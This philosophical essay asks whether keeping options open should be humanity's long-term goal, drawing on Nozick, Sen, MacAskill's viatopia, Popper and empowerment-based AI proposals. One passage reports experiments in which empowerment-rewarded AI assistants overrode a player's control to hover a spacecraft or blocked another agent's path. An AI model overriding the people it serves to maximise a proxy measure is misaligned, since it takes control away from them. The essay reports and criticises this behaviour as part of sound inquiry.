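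DiGiovanni replies that they understate how easily such spending could backfire. Their calculation does not address this, because making each factor smaller brings the benefit closer to zero but never makes it negative. They say elsewhere that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work at least as likely to do harm as to succeed. But that judgement is about the work's known effects, and DiGiovanni's doubt is mainly about the effects nobody can foresee.

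Both sides also cite altruists' track record. DiGiovanni thinks altruists have often discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look bad. For example, people who persuaded others to eat less beef later worried that those they persuaded would eat more chicken, which means raising and killing far more animals. In the July discussion, Ben West replied that altruists had known of this problem since at least 2007, so they may have misjudged a known risk. West also thought altruists' debates had mostly become more precise since 2016, without large, unpredictable jumps. DiGiovanni answered that people may have known of such risks only vaguely, and so given them too little weight.

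In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), West treats unawareness as a shortage of time to work out what our knowledge implies, and argues that we can estimate and limit it. This account fits the case of beef and chicken, since anyone who knew the sizes of the animals could have worked out the problem. It fits less well when people lack the facts, as people in the Middle Ages did about the benefits of science.

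Ignorance alone does not require a wide range. A questioner in the July discussion gave the example of an urn of biased coins, each with a black side and a grey side. For every coin that favours black, another favours grey by the same amount. Someone who draws a coin does not know its bias but should still give grey a probability of exactly one half. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks we have general reasons, such as biases in which ideas occur to us, to doubt that unforeseen effects are symmetrical. If so, the range should perhaps be only as wide as those biases could plausibly make it.

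Buhler has since qualified the sceptical view. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) notes that nobody has drawn a clear line between problems we understand well enough to trust our best guess and problems where we must suspend judgement. Everyday decisions also involve unawareness, and DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. So the delegates cannot settle the matter just by pointing out that their vote will have effects they haven't thought of.

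Strong enough evidence could settle the question. Buhler imagines discovering that civilisations likely to do more harm than good nearly always die out before they industrialise. Our survival past that point would then suggest that our future is worth protecting, even if we had overlooked other effects. Nobody has found such evidence. More modestly, the delegates could compare what the founders of past provisional regimes, such as Intelsat's, expected with what happened. If surprises had rarely outweighed the expected benefits, the delegates would have some reason to use a narrow range for the next few decades. They would still have no comparable record for the million years after that.

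## Asking what the best outcome would be if options were the goal

The delegates have treated open options as a guide to a good future, but they can't foresee enough of that future to check whether the guide is reliable. They might give up on checking and make open options their goal. To see whether that would be wise, we can ask what kind of future they would then be aiming for.

### After the last choice

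Suppose the delegates discover that both charters would turn out equally well, whichever state the world is in. The payoffs become:

| Policy | State 1 (60%) | State 2 (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt charter A now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Adopt charter B now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, learn the state, then choose | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With the original payoffs, waiting was worth 92 and the option value was 32. Now the option value is zero, and adding fifty more charters worth 60 each would leave it at zero. The successors' reliability no longer matters, because neither choice would be a mistake. If keeping the provisional rule reduced the payoff by even 1, the delegates should give it up.

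The same reasoning applies to any number of choices. Whoever makes the last one has no further options to preserve and can only pick an outcome. If every outcome is worth 60, the last choice is worth 60, however many options it includes. The choice before it can only lead to positions worth 60, so it is also worth 60, and the same is true of every earlier choice back to the present. Options therefore have no value as a means unless some outcomes are better than others.

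A world that goes on forever might have no last choice. But an outcome is a whole history, so if all histories are equally good, choosing one over another can't make the world better. The argument requires the whole histories to be equally good, not just their end states. Two countries may end up as equally good republics, but the option of a referendum is still valuable if the alternative is a civil war.

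The traditional measure in economics values a set of options only by its best option. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that, by this measure, consumers would be no worse off if they lost every option except the one they would have chosen anyway. Sen doubts that this is right, because it assumes that having a choice has no value of its own.

The delegates must either say which outcomes make options worth having, in which case those outcomes are the real goal, or value options for their own sake. In the second case, they can't just aim to have as many options as possible at the end, since none remain after the last choice. They have to count the options people have along the way.

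### Never using the options

Suppose the delegates score each decade by the number of courses open to them. Under the provisional rule they have three: adopt A, adopt B or renew the rule. After they adopt a charter, they have only one, which is to live with it. If they adopt charter A after ten decades, their score over a hundred decades is 10 × 3 + 90 × 1 = 120. If they renew the rule every time, their score is 300.

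The delegates would get the highest score by meeting every ten years for a thousand years and never letting anyone settle anywhere. That might be a good outcome if space is best left untouched. But then the delegates should aim to keep it that way, and a permanent ban on settlement would protect it better than a rule they could end at any meeting.

An AI system has behaved in a similar way. Researchers trained it to help people land a spacecraft in a computer game, rewarding it partly for the game's score and partly for the player's empowerment, the measure of how much an agent can influence later states. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the system tended to override the player and hover, which left the spacecraft more directions to move in than landing would.

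A commenter described this experiment in a discussion of Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), and added that people often want to commit themselves even though it leaves them with less power, as when tourists board a submarine or environmental protesters let someone tie them to a tree. Cannell replied that hovering gives the player more options only in the short term. If fuel were limited and the crew could live for years after landing, a system that looked further ahead would land. This is a good answer about hovering, but the system would land only to have more options later, and would then have the same reason not to use them up.

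### Power and what people want it for

Cannell's proposal is more plausible than endless hovering. Wealth, health, knowledge and influence are useful for almost any distant aim, so people with very different aims should make similar near-term plans, and those plans should become more alike as people give more weight to later benefits. Cannell concludes that an advanced AI system would not need a detailed model of human values, because it could help people by making them more powerful. Cannell also thinks that much of what people enjoy, including social status, curiosity and many games, developed because it made our ancestors more capable.

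Cannell cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues as early evidence. An artificial assistant tried to keep as many places as possible within another agent's reach, without knowing what that agent wanted. In a simple grid, it learned to open a door for the other agent. When it planned far enough ahead, it also moved out of the way, which let the agent reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. But it blocked the tunnel when it planned only a short way ahead, because an agent inside would have fewer places to go.

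An example with money shows what this argument gets right. Suppose two people each have $100 to invest at 5 per cent a year. One wants to spend it on the largest possible feast in fifty years, and the other wants the largest possible bank balance. Both should leave the $100 invested for fifty years, after which each will have about $1,147. Anyone who helped them grow richer would have served both equally well, without needing to know who had which goal. Their goals require different actions only after the fifty years, when one spends the money on the feast and the other keeps it in the bank.

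Several commenters objected that an AI system that cared only about people's power would treat everyone like the second person, wanting them to gather resources and never spend them. One commenter insisted that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, even if evolution gave them these desires because they were useful. Another compared a person's changing values to water flowing downhill. So many rivers lead to the ocean that the water there keeps no trace of where it began. Similarly, the system might persuade everyone to want power for its own sake, whatever they had wanted before.

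Cannell answered that the system would have no reason to change people's long-term goals, since empowering people means making them better able to achieve whatever goals they have. But if the measure of power doesn't refer to goals, the system has no reason to protect those goals either.

Cannell accepts that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value, which is why the title includes the word "almost". An AI system would have to learn people's short-term values directly and combine them with empowerment, so that it could let someone spend $100 on a good meal tonight. Cannell thinks that short-term values are much easier to learn and that empowerment would therefore still solve most of the problem.

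The concession doesn't address the feast, which is fifty years away. People's long-term values include what they eventually want to do with their power, and the commenter who defended fun pointed out that these values will determine what fills the far future. Cannell replies that values are likely to change, so locking in today's would be dangerous. That is a reason to let later people decide what to do with their power, but it repeats the option-value argument, which works only if they will decide well.

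### The greatest diversity of states

*Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a response to Cannell on the same forum, proposes a different goal. Its author thinks people may well create a machine that maximises something, and argues that the least harmful thing for it to maximise is the diversity of states in the universe, both over the whole of history and in the end state.

The author uses "diversity" to mean differences in kind. The sequence 0123456789 is more diverse than 1010101010, which only alternates between two digits, and a cat differs more from a chair than from a dog. The machine would have to check whether each action destroyed more states than it created. The author expects this check to protect ecosystems, since they keep producing new forms of life.

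Unlike a society that never uses its options, a diverse universe would realize many possibilities, but some of them would be terrible. Adding a new kind of agony to a universe with a thousand kinds of happy life would make it more diverse. A count of kinds also leaves out how many people live each kind of life. Replacing a billion people who live one kind of happy life with a single such person would not reduce diversity, and filling the freed space with a new form of misery would increase it.

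The author would add further aims, including people's well-being, but says that more fundamental aims should take priority and lists diversity as the most fundamental, so well-being would lose in a conflict between the two. A universe full of strange ecosystems may well be less harmful than most things a machine could produce by maximising the wrong goal. But the author also claims that even in the best case, we need a large number of states that differ in kind. The example of the new agony counts against this stronger claim.

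A diverse universe also would not necessarily give anyone many options. A thousand settlements could each enforce a different way of life and forbid anyone to leave, so that each person would have only one way to live.

### Communities that people can leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the freedom to leave central to his account of utopia in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought people differ too much for any single community to be best for everyone. He therefore proposed a "meta-utopia", in which a minimal state protects everyone's rights and people are free to form, join and leave communities of many kinds.

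Bader's *The framework for utopia* sets out the thought experiment behind this idea. You can create any world you like, including its inhabitants, but they can do the same, and anyone who can think of a better world will leave yours for it. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world in which they would rather live. Nozick counts a stable world as a utopia for the people in it. In real life, communities take the place of worlds, and the framework succeeds fully when everyone belongs to a community they wouldn't want to exchange for any other.

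Bader shows that variety is useful in this ideal only because people want different things, so options are not its goal. If everybody wanted the same kind of community, the ideal would be a single kind, and keeping others going would make things worse. The ideal doesn't require choice either, since a community passes the test if its members want to stay, even if somebody forced them to join, brainwashed them into liking it or killed everyone who was dissatisfied. Nozick's separate theory of rights forbids such methods, but the test does not. The test also concerns only institutions, so people may live under the institutions they think best and still be unhappy because they are ill or lonely.

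People may also be formally free to leave a community but unable to do so in practice. Bader notes that people may stay in a community they dislike because moving would cost too much. This would be a serious problem in space, where a journey to another star might take longer than a lifetime. Most settlers could have nowhere to go even if a charter guaranteed everyone the right to leave.

A framework of many communities may not last, either. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes two ways it could fail. One culture might replace all the others by force, by propaganda or simply by attracting converts. Or communities could protect themselves by closing their borders and filtering information, which would trap their own members. A lasting framework therefore needs borders open enough for people to leave, and communities robust enough to survive newcomers and new ideas.

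Even if that balance held forever, Ramsahoye would not be satisfied. He calls a world of good communities that never learn from one another "perpetual pluralism", and counts it as a lesser moral catastrophe because nothing would lead people towards better ways of life. Bader argues that even if one kind of society is objectively best, life is too complicated for anyone to design it from scratch, so people have to try out many communities and drop what fails. On this argument, variety is a way to search for the best society, and we would need less of it once we had found it.

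MacAskill's "morally exploratory world", in *What We Owe the Future*, includes such a search. Its core idea is that if people can choose freely between societies, the best societies will win out over time. Suppose half of all settlers live under charter A and half under charter B, and a tenth of those under A move to B each decade. After two centuries, about 94 per cent will live under B. If B is the better charter, free choice will have done what the delegates hoped their successors would do, without anyone having to judge between the two.

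But people would move in the same numbers if B were merely more comfortable. They might prefer B for its cheap meat, which its farms produce by cruel methods, and the animals can't move to A. People who are not yet born can't move either, so a society could attract newcomers by using up what its descendants will need. Where people choose to live is useful evidence about which society is best for them, but weaker evidence about which is best overall. If the worse society wins, its rivals may disappear, and people will lose the alternatives that could have helped them see their mistake.

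### Viatopia

MacAskill's more recent idea, viatopia, doesn't require many communities or any other particular arrangement. A society qualifies if it is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody knows yet what that future would look like. MacAskill gives a more exact definition in the notes to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay on what should follow the development of AI far more capable than people:

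- A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would give.
- A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50 per cent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

MacAskill treats an outcome as the whole history of a society. So someone who thinks a benevolent dictator's seizure of power would spoil whatever came after it can deny that the result is near-best.

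The number of options isn't part of the definition. The table applies the definition to three invented societies, on a scale where a best feasible outcome is worth 100.

| Society | What may happen | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | A thousand futures are within reach, with a 10% chance of one worth 100 and a 90% chance of one worth 20 | 28 | No |
| Settled | One future, worth 55, is certain | 55 | Yes |
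| Reckless | There is a 75% chance of a future worth 100 and a 25% chance of one worth −100 | 50 | Yes |

The open society has by far the most options and is the only one that fails the exact definition of viatopia. The settled society meets it with no options left, though nobody would normally describe that society as on track for a near-best future. The exact definition is therefore looser than the informal one. It also admits the reckless society, which has a one in four chance of disaster. For people who reject precise measures of value, MacAskill suggests defining viatopia as a state with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. Neither the settled nor the reckless society meets this second definition.

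The present world would also fail, on figures MacAskill has used elsewhere as an illustration. If we have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and can then expect 10 per cent of the best feasible value, the expected value is 8 per cent, which would have to rise more than sixfold to reach 50 per cent.

MacAskill treats options as a means. He suggests that some things would help a society whatever future it wanted, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society steer well, including preserving a wide variety of possible futures, encouraging people to reflect on their values and helping better arguments win. He calls the list provisional. If a society could do better with fewer options, he would have to change the list but not the definition.

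A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested making viatopia permanent, or "all the way down". Society would always be working toward something better and would never give a final answer to the question of how to live. The reader worried that people in a viatopia might eventually settle on a vision that seemed grand to them but was narrow and mistaken. That danger is real, and people who could still change course would be better placed to escape it.

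A viatopia could last forever only if life within it were already good enough to supply most of the value of a best feasible outcome. If its people only prepared for a good future and never lived in one, a well-informed observer would know this and value their society at less than half of a best feasible outcome, so it would not be a viatopia. People in a permanent viatopia would have to enjoy music, friendship and discovery now, while remaining willing to change their minds about how to organise them. So the reader's proposal is attractive if it means staying open to correction while living well, but not if it means putting off the good life.

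### Valuing freedom for itself

If an outcome is a whole history, it includes the options people had as well as what they did with them. Someone who values freedom for its own sake can therefore accept the backward argument but deny that the outcomes are equally good. Two histories in which everyone does the same things may differ in value because people could have done otherwise in only one of them.

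Sen's capability approach, a theory of how to judge whether people's lives are going well, gives a reason to think that options can matter even when they are never used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* compares two people who are equally undernourished, one because she is fasting and the other because he is starving. Judged only by their nutrition, they are doing equally badly, but she could eat and he has no food. Sen thinks we should consider both what people achieve, which he calls "functionings", and what they are effectively free to achieve, which he calls "capability". If somebody took away the food that the first person had declined, her body would be in the same condition, but she would no longer be fasting, because fasting requires having the option to eat.

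Sen says people should be able to do things like stay well nourished, avoid preventable illness and move about freely. He is interested in whether people can live in ways they have reason to value, so his approach gives little support to simply multiplying options.

The philosopher Ian Carter makes a bolder claim, which rests on a distinction that Garnett explains. The freedom to practise a religion has "specific" value as the freedom to do that particular thing. Freedom has "non-specific" value if it is also good simply as freedom, whatever it allows us to do. In an interview with Costella (2021), *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter said that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard rather than defining it through other goods such as well-being. When they argue that people should have more freedom, or equal freedom, they assume that freedom comes in amounts and that the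 amount matters. Carter tries to explain what that means and why freedom should count as a fundamental value.

Freedom can have non-specific value and still be valuable as a means to something else. Friedrich Hayek argued that each of us benefits mostly from freedoms that other people use, because nobody can predict which freedoms will lead to progress. This reason to protect freedom in general would disappear if progress made no outcome better than any other. Carter's view avoids the backward argument only if freedom makes a history better in its own right.

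In *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, Pellegrino (2014) gives an example that seems to support this view, then argues against the view. Vasilij and Rose are both communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow under a dictatorship, agrees with everything the party teaches and is perfectly happy. Rose lives in New York, where she could have joined any party, and is just as happy as a communist activist. Both have the life they want, but many people would say Rose's is better. If so, the reason seems to be the options she had but did not take.

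Pellegrino then compares three other lives. Ludwig's family started him on the piano before he could choose, and he has had a rich life as a pianist. Franz chose music later and became an acclaimed violinist. Wolfgang drifted freely from one failed project to another, and his life is pointless. The natural ranking seems to be Franz first, Ludwig second and Wolfgang last. Ranking them by freedom alone would put Wolfgang level with Franz and above Ludwig. Carter's supporters can avoid this by counting achievements as well as freedom, but they still have to say how much each counts.

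The same problem arises for whole societies. Suppose we score a society by how well its people live, plus a fixed amount for each option they have. In a flourishing society, people's lives are worth 90 and they have three options, while in a miserable one their lives are worth −50. If each option adds only 0.01, the miserable society still ranks higher once it has more than 14,003 options. A smaller amount per option raises the number needed but never rules the result out. A closely related result, which Pellegrino calls the "Liberal Repugnant Conclusion", is that for any set of options that includes valuable ones, some larger set of worthless ones would be better.

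It also matters why the people with so many options are miserable. If one of the options were good, and they could recognise and take it, their misery would be temporary. A society that stays miserable must have only bad options or be unable to recognise or take the good ones. It is hard to see what its people gain from having thousands of options.

We can avoid the conclusion by limiting how much value options can add. If they can never add more than 20, the miserable society is worth at most −30, however many options it has. Pellegrino instead proposes that freedom adds no value itself but allows other things to have their full value. Franz's music makes his life better partly because he chose it, while Wolfgang's freedom has nothing good to enhance. Both solutions leave a place for freedom in the ideal outcome, but neither makes maximising the number of options the goal.

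People who value freedom in any of these ways should care about the options individuals have in their own lives, which may differ greatly from the options open to humanity as a whole. Suppose charter A permanently guaranteed millions of settlers a choice of work, neighbours and beliefs, and an affordable way to leave. It would close off every future that charter B could have led to, but it might still give people more of the freedom that Sen and Carter value than a thousand years of the provisional rule, under which the delegates could choose between two charters and nobody else could choose to settle.

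## Asking whether an ethics that names no outcome still aims at one

Until now the delegates have judged each charter by the outcomes it might lead to, even when they counted freedom as part of a good outcome. Some may object to the whole exercise because they think nobody is entitled to decide where humanity ends up. They may want the assembly to solve problems as they arise, respect people's rights and leave later generations free to choose. This would be a non-outcome ethics, which judges acts by rules, rights or procedures and not by their results. It seems to suit people who want to keep options open without saying what the options are for, though its followers may still be aiming at an outcome they have overlooked.

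### Views without a destination

In his writing against totalitarianism around the time of the Second World War, the philosopher Karl Popper opposed "utopian engineering", which remodels a whole society to fit a blueprint (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). Nobody can foresee the effects of so large a change, and if many institutions change at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. The planners also need so much power that people stop criticising them, so they don't hear about their mistakes. Popper instead recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers change one institution at a time to reduce a definite problem, such as unemployment, then watch the results and adjust. *The Politics of Democracy*, a review from 1951, contrasts fighting for a supposed final good with fighting the greatest and most visible evils.

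This method works best when reformers can undo what they have tried, so it suits small trial settlements but not a permanent charter. Popper took a similar approach to government. He thought the main question was how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, and the option he most wanted a society to preserve was the ability to undo a mistake. He valued democracy chiefly because voters can remove a government without bloodshed.

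Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, coined the word "protopia" for a world that gets slightly better each year. Eklof (2024), in *Protopia*, traces the word to a 2011 blog post in which Kelly wrote that he had never met a utopia he would want to live in. Kelly (2014), in *The Technium*, accepts that new technologies create almost as many problems as they solve. A stone hammer, for example, can be used to build a house or kill a neighbour. But nobody had that choice before hammers existed, and Kelly considers each new choice a good in itself that tips the balance slightly towards progress. The weak point is that the person who gains this choice can use it to take every choice away from someone else. Kelly also thinks that bans only postpone a technology, and that we learn to steer it by using it. That is plausible for hammers, but not for an invention whose first misuse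 would be catastrophic.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, distinguishes historical principles of justice from end-result principles. Suppose ten families on each of two moons hold the same amounts of land. On one moon they bought it from willing sellers, and on the other they seized it. Someone who applies an end-result principle looks only at who holds what, so they must judge the two moons alike. Nozick's historical view aims at no particular distribution. It counts a distribution as just if people acquired their holdings fairly and passed them on by fair transfers, or if someone has put right any past injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* adds that, in his later work, he held that a society may force people only to respect one another's negative rights, which are rights against interference.

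Many liberals also think the state should not favour any view of the good life, a position called liberal neutrality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, Nozick and Rawls both thought the state exists to provide conditions in which people can define the good life for themselves, as long as they leave others able to do the same.

Other writers describe what we owe to later generations without saying how those generations should live. The economist Robert Solow argued in a 1991 lecture on sustainability that we should leave them the option or the capacity to live as well as we do. The lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argued in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) that each generation should conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that later ones can solve their own problems and pursue their own values. *The Freedom of Future People* (Schmidt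 2023) defends "long-term liberalism", the view that freedom should be a central goal of institutions and that we should often pay special attention to how much freedom people will have in the far future. Schmidt gives the example of a German climate law that postponed too much of the work of cutting emissions. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against the law in 2021 because the constitution protects people's freedom over time, and it did not need to decide what later Germans ought to do with that freedom.

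A critic who thinks that views like these implicitly aim at an outcome could mean any of four things:

- We can rewrite the view as a ranking of outcomes.
- Following the view has a predictable long-run result.
- People who hold the view need a picture of what is good to decide which options matter.
- People who hold the view intend to bring about some end state.

### Rewriting a rule as a ranking

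Philosophers call this rewriting "consequentializing". James Dreier does it by counting whatever a moral theory treats as relevant to an act as part of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, we say instead that a broken promise is a bad consequence. We can do this even if breaking the promise causes no further harm, because an outcome is a whole history and includes the act itself. Applied to Nozick's historical principle, the same method ranks histories with theft below histories without it. But it doesn't rank end states, because the two moons end up with the same distribution of land.

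The rewriting becomes harder when people can break a rule once to stop others from breaking it more often. Suppose a company will strip-mine five moons, ruining each for any other use, unless the delegates strip-mine a sixth. May the delegates close one option to stop the company from closing five others?

| | The delegates mine one moon | The delegates refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Moons that anyone ruins | 1 | 5 |
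| Moons that the delegates ruin | 1 | 0 |

If preserving options is a goal, the delegates should mine the sixth moon, because losing one moon is better than losing five, but if they are under a constraint not to close options, they should refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, by Douglas Portmore, discusses a parallel case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people are sure that you must not kill the sixth stranger. They will probably be less sure that the delegates must not mine the sixth moon, since an empty moon has no rights. The constraint becomes more convincing if settlers live on that moon and would lose their homes. So a constraint against closing options seems to require that someone have a claim to the option.

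Schmidt similarly distinguishes between promoting freedom, where more of it is better, and respecting freedom, which means not taking it from people. Human extinction would destroy an enormous amount of future freedom, so people who want to promote freedom have a strong reason to prevent it. But on Schmidt's assumptions, respecting freedom gives us no reason to create people so that they can be free. It therefore gives us a much weaker reason to prevent extinction, mainly that people might have too little freedom before everyone died. Longtermists who treat preserving options purely as a constraint lose much of their usual argument for preventing extinction.

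Under a ranking that merely counts every ruined moon as bad, the delegates should mine. To reproduce the constraint, consequentializers usually let the ranking differ from one agent to another. The delegates then rank a history in which they ruin one moon below a history in which the company ruins five. Portmore defends this step on the grounds that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

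Even this may not be enough. Suppose the delegates know that they will give way to pressure and ruin five moons next decade unless they ruin one now. If their aim were to ruin as few moons as possible themselves, they would have to ruin one now. If the constraint forbids even that, the ranking must also depend on when they act. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the project as letting value vary with both the agent and the time. Its example is an absolute ban on lying, which we can restate, roughly, as the view that each person should treat their own lies as infinitely bad.

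Infinite badness is a problem when people are unsure what their acts will do. If closing an option is infinitely bad and every vote has some small chance of closing one, then every vote has an expected value of minus infinity, and the ranking gives no guidance. A finite penalty avoids this but weakens the constraint. If the delegates treat each moon they ruin as ten times as bad as one that somebody else ruins, they will refuse to mine one moon to save five, but will mine one to save eleven.

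#### Rules that do not fit any single ranking

Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that some moral theories cannot be recast as consequentialist. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right acts are the available ones whose outcomes rank highest. He proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions, and some rules about options violate each of them.

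One condition is that the same choice between worlds must have the same right answer for everybody. A constraint against ruining moons violates this condition. Suppose the choice is between a history in which the delegates ruin one moon and one in which the company ruins five. Under the constraint, the delegates should choose the second and the company should choose the first. In Brown's view, giving each agent a separate ranking doesn't help, because there is then no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise. Dreier and Portmore use a looser definition of "consequentialism" that allows such rankings, so their dispute with Brown is partly about what the word should cover.

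Another condition is that every situation must allow at least one right act. An absolute ban on closing options breaks this condition, because every vote the delegates could cast, including a vote to wait, closes some option. Few people will want to defend a rule like this, and Dreier considers theories that produce such dilemmas implausible.

The remaining condition is that if one outcome is right and another is wrong in the same choice, the second can't become right in a different choice where the first is still available. Brown's counterexample uses well-being, but it also works for options. Suppose a government must leave its successors at least 80 per cent as many options as the best available policy would leave. Its three policies would leave 100, 80 and 120 options. Since 80 per cent of 120 is 96, it may leave 100 but not 80. If a policy that leaves 60 options replaces the one that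 leaves 120, the best policy leaves 100, so the government may leave either 100 or 80. No fixed ranking fits both results, because the first choice requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to tie.

A rule with a fixed floor is easier to rewrite as a ranking of outcomes. If a government must leave at least 90 options whenever it can, and may do anything if it can't, we can rank all outcomes with at least 90 options equal first and all the others equal last. So "leave enough" fits a single ranking and "leave nearly as many as you could" does not, although the two rules sound almost the same. This difference doesn't show whether people who follow one rule care more about outcomes than people who follow the other.

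#### Why a ranking does not reveal an aim

Even a perfect rewriting of a theory in consequentialist terms matches only its conclusions about which acts are right. Brown deliberately defines consequentialism so that it makes no claim about why they are right. He gives the example of a painter who is asked to turn a red house blue and instead builds an identical blue house next door. The painter has not done the job, because the first house is still red. Similarly, a consequentialist theory that agrees with Nozick's about every act may still be a different theory. Brown avoids this problem only by defining "the good" as whatever we ought to maximise, which may not be what we ordinarily mean by it.

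The method also works in reverse. Portmore's entry explains how to rewrite utilitarianism as a version of Kant's ethics. We start from the principle that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity, then assume that an act shows proper respect exactly when it produces the most pleasure. If rewriting Nozick's view proved that his followers really aim at the best outcome, this rewriting would prove that utilitarians really aim at respecting humanity.

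Portmore has a better argument than the possibility of rewriting, which is that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for preferring some outcomes to others, so a ranking can explain why an act is right. Critics of this view since the 1920s, including W. D. Ross, have argued the reverse, that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it was wrong. A defender of rules can answer Portmore without settling that dispute. Suppose the delegates refuse to mine the sixth moon because they prefer histories in which they leave other people's homes alone. They then care about an outcome in the broad sense, but only about one event in it, and that event is compatible with every possible end state for humanity.

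### Where a procedure leads

People who follow a procedure may produce an outcome that none of them chose. In Nozick's invisible-hand explanation of the state, people hire firms to protect them, one firm comes to dominate each territory, and that firm gradually becomes a minimal state, although nobody set out to found one.

A simple model shows how strong such tendencies can be. A society counts as open here if its members can still change its institutions. If every open society has a 1 per cent chance per century of closing for good, the share still open after n centuries is 0.99ⁿ. The table compares this with a case in which the risk starts at 1 per cent but falls by a tenth each century.

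| Centuries | Share still open if the risk stays at 1% | Share still open if the risk keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

With a constant risk, nearly every society closes eventually, even if all its members want it to stay open. Suppose also that three-quarters of the societies that close become dictatorships, because dictators are better than anyone else at making their rule permanent, and the rest settle into a way of life their members like. After 100 centuries, 48 per cent of societies are dictatorships, 16 per cent have settled happily and 37 per cent are still open. Dictatorship is then the most common long-run result of the procedure, even if everyone who follows it hates dictators.

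Popper would object to reading the model as a forecast. He accepted that history contains trends but denied that it has laws, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. He also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends partly on future knowledge, which we can't predict without already having it. The model avoids part of this objection because it doesn't predict which societies will close or when. But Popper dated the first open society to Athens in the fifth century BC, and nobody has observed enough of them over enough centuries to estimate the risk that one will close.

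His point about conditions matters more, because the second column of the table depends on it. If people can make the risk fall fast enough, about 90 per cent of societies stay open forever. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, describe research by Acemoglu and Robinson on why this might happen. Countries where many people can take part in the economy tend to develop political systems that include more people, which then open the economy further. The opposite happens where a small group extracts most of the wealth and uses it to take control of the government. So two societies that begin with the same risk of closing may have very different futures.

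Small improvements can also lead to a predictable outcome. Suppose life under private ownership is worth 60 points, life under common ownership is worth 80, and any mixture of the two is worth 50. A society that starts with private ownership and accepts only changes that make things better immediately will stay there, because the first step towards common ownership would make life worse by 10 points. Forethought compares protopianism to a climber who always walks uphill and so may never reach the highest hill. Even endless progress may be small in total. If a society gains 10 points in its first century and half as much in each century as in the one before, it gets better forever but never gains more than 20 points in all.

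A defender of procedure can best reply that foreseeing a result differs from aiming at it. A driver knows that a journey will wear down the tyres, but doesn't drive in order to wear them down. Similarly, people who vote for an open society don't aim at the dictatorship that may one day replace it.

This answers the charge of having a hidden aim, but people still have to think about the result. Delegates who learn that a procedure usually ends in dictatorship have a reason to change it, even without ranking end states. They can object that a dictator would violate people's rights or take away future people's chance to decide for themselves.

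This answer isn't always available to a strict follower of Nozick. Suppose the settlers on a moon sell their land one by one, without fraud or force, until one company owns all of it and their children must accept its terms or leave. On the historical principle, the result is just because every sale was fair. Nozick limited what people may acquire and keep, to protect others from being made worse off, but that limit may not help children who are well fed and have hardly any say in how they live. Anyone who wants to stop the sales because the children would have so little say is judging the procedure partly by the options it leaves.

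### Deciding which options deserve protection

No society can protect every option, so anyone who wants to protect options has to choose among them. Popper's reformers likewise have to choose among problems, because they cannot tackle them all at once. He advised them to start with suffering, for several reasons. Someone in misery makes a direct appeal for help, while someone already doing well makes no similar appeal for more happiness. We also know misery from experience, whereas new kinds of happiness are hard to judge before anyone has tried them. And people with different ideals can agree more easily to fight poverty or disease than on what would make everyone happy.

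This advice relies on a view about what matters. If it were the only standard for judging whole histories, the ideal would be a history with no suffering, and a universe with nobody in it would be as good as any other. But Popper offered the advice as a guide to public policy, and he also valued freedom. He added that we must not use one generation's misery as a mere means to a later generation's happiness. People can know that a famine is bad, and that they should end it before building an opera house, without any idea of what the best possible society would be like.

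MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that solving urgent problems one by one is not enough when many huge problems arrive together. His example is whether to speed up artificial intelligence to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down so people have time to become wiser and safer. Popper's standard is some help, since it gives us a measure for comparing the policies, which is how much suffering each would prevent. But that comparison requires forecasting the effects of a very large social change, which Popper thought nobody could do. Reformers who want to follow him might do better to choose the policy that is easier to reverse, if one is.

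Those who say we should leave options to later generations also need a standard of value. Solow's duty requires a way to judge whether later people could live as well as we do. He thought knowledge and machinery can often replace a natural resource we have used up, so a generation that cut down a forest and invested the proceeds well might have done its duty. Brown Weiss would be less likely to accept this, because losing the forest reduces the diversity of what later people inherit. Schmidt's assumption that better options add more to a person's freedom than worse ones requires a criterion for "better", as does any useful measure of options.

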